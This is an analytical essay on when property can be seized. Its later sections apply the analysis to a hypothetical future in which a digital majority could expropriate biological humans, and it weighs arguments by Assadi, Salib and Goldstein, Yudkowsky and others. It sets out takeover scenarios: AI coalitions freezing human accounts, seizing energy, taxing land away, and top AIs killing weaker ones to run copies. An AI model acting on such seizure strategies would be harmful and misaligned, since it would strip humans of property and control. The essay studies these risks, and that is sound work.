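Owners can move shares in a mine or deeds to it out of the country even though they can't move the mine, but these claims are worth only what the keeper of the registry and the holder of the land will honour. Suppose a deed to land worth 100 has a 95% chance of staying on the register, and whoever occupies the land has a 5% chance of respecting the register. The deed is then worth 4.75, and a perfectly secure register would raise its value only to 5.

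Recording land titles on a blockchain would not protect the land from seizure. Unlike a bitcoin, which is nothing more than its ledger entry, a field exists apart from the record of who owns it, and soldiers can occupy it without changing that record.

Fidel Castro's government nationalised American-owned land, sugar mills and refineries in Cuba around 1960. The United States government later certified 5,913 of the owners' claims, worth about $1.9 billion before interest. The owners had their government's support and excellent records, but by 2020 Cuba had still not paid the certified claims.

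A legal claim can still hurt a seizer who has to sell through places he does not control. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British company that had run it sued buyers of the oil. A court in Aden, then a British colony, awarded the company the cargo of the tanker *Rose Mary*, which had put in there. Courts in Italy and Japan refused to do the same for other cargoes, but the lawsuits and a boycott by the major oil companies kept most Iranian oil off the market until a settlement in 1954. This lowered V in the formula, but it would not have worked against a seizer who burned the oil himself.

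Financial claims also protect individuals better than they protect owners as a group. McKinsey notes that every financial asset is somebody else's liability, so worldwide the two cancel out and only real assets remain. A landowner in one country can move his wealth by selling his land and buying shares in another country's property. If a seizer threatens both countries, those shares are claims on property the seizer also threatens to take. As the seizer's reach grows, f for financial claims falls towards f for the land, factories and mines behind them.

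### If AI makes other things cheap

Several economists expect artificial intelligence to raise the value of whatever it cannot multiply. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that if machines can replace workers, factors in fixed supply, such as land, may capture much of the gain. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

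If robots make construction cheaper, landowners could gain from the savings. Suppose people will pay 100 for a house on a certain street, where construction costs 60 and the plot is worth 40. If robots cut the cost of construction to 10 and people still pay 100, the plot is worth 90. But the price of the house may also fall, for example if cheap transport makes more distant plots attractive, and the landowner then gains less.

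History gives reasons to doubt that land and raw materials will become scarcer and more valuable. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland in Britain and France was worth four to five years of national income in the early eighteenth century, but is now worth less than a tenth of one year's. Food is still essential, but farmers learned to grow much more of it on each hectare, and the rest of the economy grew. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected metals to become scarcer, bet the economist Julian Simon that five of them would become more expensive over the next ten years. Their combined price, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half, and Ehrlich paid Simon.

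The argument is therefore stronger for land where people want to live than for land or minerals in general, because new technology has repeatedly let people use less of those. Real estate still makes up about half of household wealth, even though the relative value of farmland has collapsed.

If these economists are right, the change would make owners more vulnerable. If rising land values double both V and R in the deterrence example, to 200 and 60, while K stays at 20, owners have to put more than 60% of the property at risk to deter seizure, up from 50%. They can also destroy less of it. Burning down the house would once have deprived the seizer of 60 out of 100, but would deprive him of only 10 after construction becomes cheap.

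## Biological humans facing a digital majority

Suppose late in this century digital minds do nearly all paid work and hold most of the power. Biological humans no longer earn wages and live on rent, dividends and interest from the land, mines, power plants and company shares they still own. A coalition of digital minds is strong enough to take this property and considers doing so.

Nobody knows whether such digital minds will exist, or whether they would form coalitions or want land. The scenario also assumes that humans kept their legal titles while these minds rose to power, which may be too optimistic. History gives no basis for estimating how likely any of this is, but it does suggest which terms of the net-take formula would change, and in which direction.

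Guive Assadi, a writer who works for the AI company Mechanize, describes a similar world in a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 48). He expects AIs to end up with most property because they will earn more than humans and invest the money. Humans could therefore become a small minority of owners before anyone takes anything from them.

### What would change in the estimate

Owners would probably get less warning. The owner in the earlier example needed only a day to send his securities abroad, but a coalition that ran the payment systems and share registers could plan in private and freeze every human account within seconds. As a result, f for financial wealth might fall to almost nothing.

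Detection would improve too. A seizer with abundant machine intelligence could check every purchase, shipment and building, much as French tax software checks gardens for swimming pools. These checks would not reveal a secret held only in someone's memory, but pressure on that person might. Humans who needed food might also come forward and trade their hidden wealth for it, as Soviet citizens did with their gold.

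Biological humans might have nowhere to move their assets to keep a digital majority from seizing them. Kuwait's foreign investments survived the Iraqi invasion because the United States and Britain refused to recognise the occupier. If digital minds act together across the whole world, there will be no outside government to protect human assets in this way.

Repairs would be faster, and the seizer might be more patient. If machines could reopen the flooded mine in three months instead of three years, and the seizer discounted at 1% a year instead of 5%, the delay would cost the seizer 0.25% of the mine's value instead of 13.6%. Greater patience is less certain than faster repairs, because a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience those three months as 250 years. If it discounted at 1% for each year it experienced, the delay would cost it 92% of the value.

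The last change is that nobody would need human labour or skill. These have been the hardest assets to seize, because they leave with their owner, outsiders can't see them, and they disappear if the owner dies. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* put human capital, the value of people's future earnings, at 64% of the world's wealth in 2018. In this scenario that wealth would be worth nothing, so nobody would need to seize it, and humans would be left with the kinds of property that were always easier to seize.

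Losing the value of their labour would also weaken humans' position as owners. Germany left French factories in French hands partly because French people ran them. A seizer who can run everything himself loses little by removing the owners, so R shrinks to whatever taxes and rent they pay him.

### Three kinds of property compared

The table applies the formula to three kinds of property, each worth 100 to the seizer before enforcement costs. The shares are illustrative.

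| Property | Moved (f) | Hidden (h) | Destroyed (d) | Seizer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable fortune | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 28 |
| Herd | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | about 52 |
| Human land | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 90 |

The herd's d of 0.45 overstates deliberate slaughter by the owners, because it matches the whole fall in Soviet cattle numbers, which also had other causes. With the Chinese estimate of 12–15%, the seizer would get 81–84.

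Owners can neither move nor hide land, so the seizer's gain depends only on d, the fraction of its value they destroy. He gets 70 if d is 0.3 and 50 if it is 0.5. Land is physically hard to wreck, so even 0.3 is hard to reach. A seizer who only wants somewhere to put solar panels might not care about the houses, in which case d is close to zero.

The owners would also have to destroy more of their assets to make seizure unprofitable. In the opening example, they had to destroy more than half. If machines cut the cost of enforcement from 20 to 5, and the owners pay 5 in tax instead of 30 because they no longer work, they would have to destroy more than 90%.

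The portable fortune looks safe only because the table assumes it can be moved to a refuge. If the refuge disappears and the owner can still hide 30% of the fortune, the seizer gets 70 instead of 28. If the refuge remains but the owner can hide nothing, the seizer gets 40. With neither protection, the seizer gets all 100, which is more than he gets from the land. The refuge therefore protects movable wealth much more than hiding does, and its loss is probably the most damaging of the changes.

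### Rival digital powers

A split among the digital minds is the change most likely to restore a refuge. If several digital powers compete, one may shelter human claims to attract investment, to deny a rival the property, or to show that it keeps its agreements. Humans could then move their financial wealth as Kuwait did, and f would rise again.

A friendly power could not move humans' land out of a hostile power's territory, but it could make the land less profitable to seize. It could lower V by refusing to buy what the land produced, as the major oil companies did with Iranian oil after 1951, or raise K by threatening to retaliate.

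Rivalry doesn't guarantee protection, however. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, yet they divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. A host can also act against owners whose assets it holds, as Western governments did when they froze the Russian central bank's reserves. Humans would be better off with several possible hosts than with one, and better off still if the hosts would lose business by mistreating them.

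### Whether digital owners would fear for their own property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a reason for restraint that does not depend on anything the owners do. He argues that if AIs own property under the same laws as humans, taking everything from humans would make each AI wonder whether it might be next. Owners who fear seizure work and invest less, so even a seizer whose own property is never taken has less to buy.

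Assadi's main example is Alaska. Property there, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the other states leave Alaska alone mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere.

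He supports this with the Bolsheviks' policy of "War Communism" between 1918 and 1921, when the state nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In the interview he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the collapse the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks also threatened almost every owner in the country, so their case is a poor guide to what happens when a seizer singles out one group.

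Governments have often taken property from an identifiable group without frightening everyone else. Many Germans bought Jewish property cheaply in the 1930s and did not conclude that their own was at risk. The Ottoman sultans mostly confiscated the estates of their own officials and left merchants alone. The line between biological and digital owners would be unusually clear, so digital owners might not fear for their own property if biological humans' property were seized.

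Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raises a version of this objection. He suggests that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't, so an AI with a job would have no reason to see itself in the humans' position. Assadi answers that AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that is useful today but expects better models to replace it will want to keep its savings, and would be unwise to help establish a rule that the useless lose everything.

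Filan then imagines top AIs that never become obsolete and do 60% of the work, while weaker AIs do the other 40%. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose their property. Suppose the top AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year and would get 5 a year from the property they seized. Then a wage rise of more than 12.5% would outweigh the gain.

The top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, which gives them a motive for conquest that human conquerors lack. But Assadi points out that a computer is much easier to break than land, so AIs who were about to lose everything could destroy their computers before the attackers took them. If he is right, weaker digital minds could threaten destruction much more effectively than human landowners could. Filan thinks owners would protect valuable computers better,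 and both treat the question as open.

Filan and Assadi also disagree about the comparison with animals. Filan argues that humans take what they want from pigs, even though some humans worry about how future AIs will treat them. Assadi says that humans can't explain a trade to an animal, whereas AIs can talk to humans. He compares AIs and humans to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man could not understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon does not rob him. That is a fair reply to the claim that a gap in ability is enough to end property rights. It is less reassuring about the scenario, because Amazon does not control the police and courts that protect the ice cream seller.

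#### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi concedes that total expropriation has sometimes benefited those who carried it out. His clearest case is the British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years earlier. Its people had far simpler technology than the settlers and no central authority that could negotiate for them. The colonists killed many of them and removed most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most soon died. Tasmanian Aboriginal people today descend from the few who survived, many through women who had lived with seal hunters.

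Assadi gives two reasons why humans might fare better than the Tasmanians did. First, the gap in ability between the British and the Tasmanians was enormous from first contact, whereas AIs and humans would start out closer together. Second, the British and the Tasmanians had never shared a system of property, which is why Assadi wants to bring AIs into the human one early.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They adopted American-style farming and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The government removed them anyway. They had largely joined the stronger side's legal system and still lost their land, and white Americans' titles seem to have been no less secure afterwards. Assadi calls the removal irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars worse. He may be right,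 but the case shows that a seizer can make this mistake and still keep the land.

Filan also worries, based on the same history, that once somebody breaks the rule, others have less reason to keep it. He supposes that each AI has an independent 0.5% chance of starting an expropriation. The chance that at least one does so is then 39% with a hundred AIs and 92% with five hundred. Assadi thinks AIs might police one another, since they would all lose if the system broke down. Filan notes that the United States could hardly have policed its own president, Andrew Jackson, who carried out the removal policy.

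The argument is also much weaker as a case against taking most of what humans own than as a case against taking all of it. Assadi regards Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy as economically rational, though he doesn't claim it was just. In his account, Jefferson wanted to teach the tribes modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. He also wanted to press them into selling the rest. A digital majority that did the same to humans would get 90 out of 100, as in the table.

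The argument depends on there being many AIs of differing ability, none of which can manage alone. Assadi accepts that a single AI that overtook everyone else within days would have no reason to respect property. His personal guess is that the chance of an explosion in AI ability driven by software alone is 5–10%. In the interview he estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

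### Trade as a reason for restraint

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue for similar rights, but they rely on the gains from trade. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side.

| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AIs | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

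Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had. A treaty would not help, because the side that broke it would destroy the courts that were supposed to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then make small, enforceable trades, each worth 3 to each side, for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. Neither side has to be kind for this to work, because war would end the trading for both.

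The result depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount stays below 0.06% per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, an endless series is worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is better however long the trading could have lasted. With one trade a day, the limit allows a discount of about 20% a year, which is plausible, but with one trade a year it allows only 0.06%.

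Trust also matters. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, because otherwise it gets nothing.

The larger difficulty for the scenario is that humans must have something to trade. Salib and Goldstein say that if humans have nothing to offer, AIs will again do best by seizing their resources. They note that AIs might buy resources from humans for a time, but only until the AIs have bought what they want.

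Leasing the land instead of selling it would not solve the problem, because a digital tenant who pays a human 4 a year for a field can stop paying and keep the field. An employer who kills his workers, by contrast, loses their work. Trade protects people best when they sell something that exists only while they are alive and willing to provide it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore put most of their hope in human labour. AIs might hire humans even after becoming better at every task, because an AI's own effort could be worth more elsewhere. In their example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers but is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. Humans don't need chips to live, and the AI can then spend its computing power on primes.

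If the AI is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because humans need energy too. The AI does the maintenance more efficiently itself, and according to Salib and Goldstein, it has an incentive to seize the world's power production and leave humans to starve. This is worrying under a digital majority because energy is one of the main things humans would still own. Salib and Goldstein also limit their analysis to AIs of roughly human ability, within wide margins, for which all-out war would be risky. War may no longer be that risky for a digital majority that already holds most of the power.

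### Whether a small cost is a reason to spare Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the more hopeful argument that digital minds with the resources of the solar system would leave some to humans because they would hardly notice the loss. Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks, even though he would hardly miss it.

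Yudkowsky also denies that comparative advantage would save humans. The theory shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not that the weaker one will earn enough to live on. He points to horses, many of which were sent to glue factories once people had cars.

His comparison fits gifts better than it fits property. Arnault does not rob strangers of $77, even though he does not give it to them. Humans in the scenario already own the land and the sunlight that falls on it, so the relevant question is why a rich person refrains from small thefts. Law and reputation are a large part of the answer, which leads back to Assadi's argument and its weaknesses.

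Others reply that very slight goodwill would be enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might care a little about what humans want, even if they care far more about other things. All the sunlight that reaches Earth is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that cared only slightly about humans could still leave it to them. But such an AI might still not respect human property, just as people who are fond of an animal often keep it where it suits them.

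David Matolcsi, in a reply to Yudkowsky, proposes a trade in which humans who keep control of AI later simulate AIs that had seized power, and reward those that spared their humans. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare Earth if doing so took few of its resources. The proposal depends on several untested assumptions about how an AI would reason, so it deserves little weight in an assessment.

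Even if one of these replies works, it works only when digital minds give up little by leaving humans their land, which means after they have built large collectors in space. The reply would therefore protect humans best when seizing their land had become least useful.

### Taking the value without taking the land

Some people in online forum debates about AI claim that it has become harder over time to gain from expropriation, much as Angell and Brooks argued about conquest. Liberman's evidence from industrial countries counts against this claim. Even if it is true, it would do little to protect humans in the scenario, because the wealth that became hard to seize would mostly belong to digital minds. Humans would own land and minerals, much like the people medieval conquerors robbed.

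A digital majority might not need to seize anything openly. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American economist Henry George wrote, "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent." Suppose a field earns 4 a year and is worth 100 at 4% interest. If the state taxes land at 36% of its market value each year, the price falls to 10 (4 divided by 0.40, the sum of the interest and tax rates) and the tax takes 3.6 of the 4. The owner keeps the deed but loses nine tenths of the field's value to the state.

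Such a tax on all land would face almost none of the responses that reduce a seizer's take. The owner can't move the land, the register already lists it, and wrecking it would cost him the little income the tax leaves him. The tax might also avoid the fear that Assadi relies on, because it would fall on every landowner and give digital landowners no reason to think they will be singled out. The state would still need to be able to use force against people who refused to pay, but it would rarely have to.

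A tax on each kilogram of matter that someone owns could look neutral but burden humans much more than digital minds. Suppose the tax is 2 per kilogram. A digital mind that earns 1,000 from each kilogram of its hardware would barely notice it. A human who earns 1.50 from each kilogram of soil, timber and brick could not pay it out of that income and would have to sell.

A human who has to sell his land because of a tax still keeps the sale price. Suppose digital buyers value a plot at 1,000 and its human owner gets only 4 a year from living there. A 1% land tax costs him 10 a year and may force him out, but he leaves with 1,000, which earns him 40 a year at 4% interest. A mild tax like this could make humans richer while moving them off their land, so it threatens those who want to keep a particular place more than those who want an income. The tax would ruin owners only if it were high enough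 to depress the price, or if they could not keep the proceeds safe.

### Threatening shared infrastructure

Humans could destroy little of their land, so they might threaten something the digital minds value more. Digital minds would depend on electricity, cooling and communications, and Filan observes that the more valuable their equipment becomes, the more there is to break. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that humans might get more protection from an automatic system that, after a takeover, would destroy resources AIs value.

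One advantage of a threat of this kind is that the threatened loss can exceed the value of the property at stake. Suppose seizing human land would bring the seizer 90, less 5 for enforcement and the 5 he already collects in tax, for a net gain of 80. If humans could impose a loss of 800, he would leave the land alone if he thought the chance of their doing so was above 10%.

Humans might again not carry out a threat to destroy infrastructure, because they would need much of it themselves for food, water and medicine, and couldn't survive without those while waiting for repairs. The seizer could also take their land but leave them a modest income, which would cost him little and would weaken their threat, as a secure tenancy weakened the householder's. The threat becomes believable if humans expect to die whatever they do, but a seizer who intends to kill them has every reason to remove their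 ability to carry it out before he reveals his plans.

An automatic system would not depend on anyone's nerve, but would carry the same risks of accidents and early attack as the householder's machine. It would also threaten digital minds that had no part in the seizure, including any rival power that might have protected human claims. Assadi's argument depends on AIs seeing humans as fellow owners who respect the same rules, and he says he is not at all optimistic about humans who attack AIs.

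The threat would probably weaken further over time. It is strongest while digital minds rely on equipment that humans run and that takes years to replace. In the scenario, digital minds already do nearly all the work, so they could add spare capacity and protection well before anyone moved against human property.
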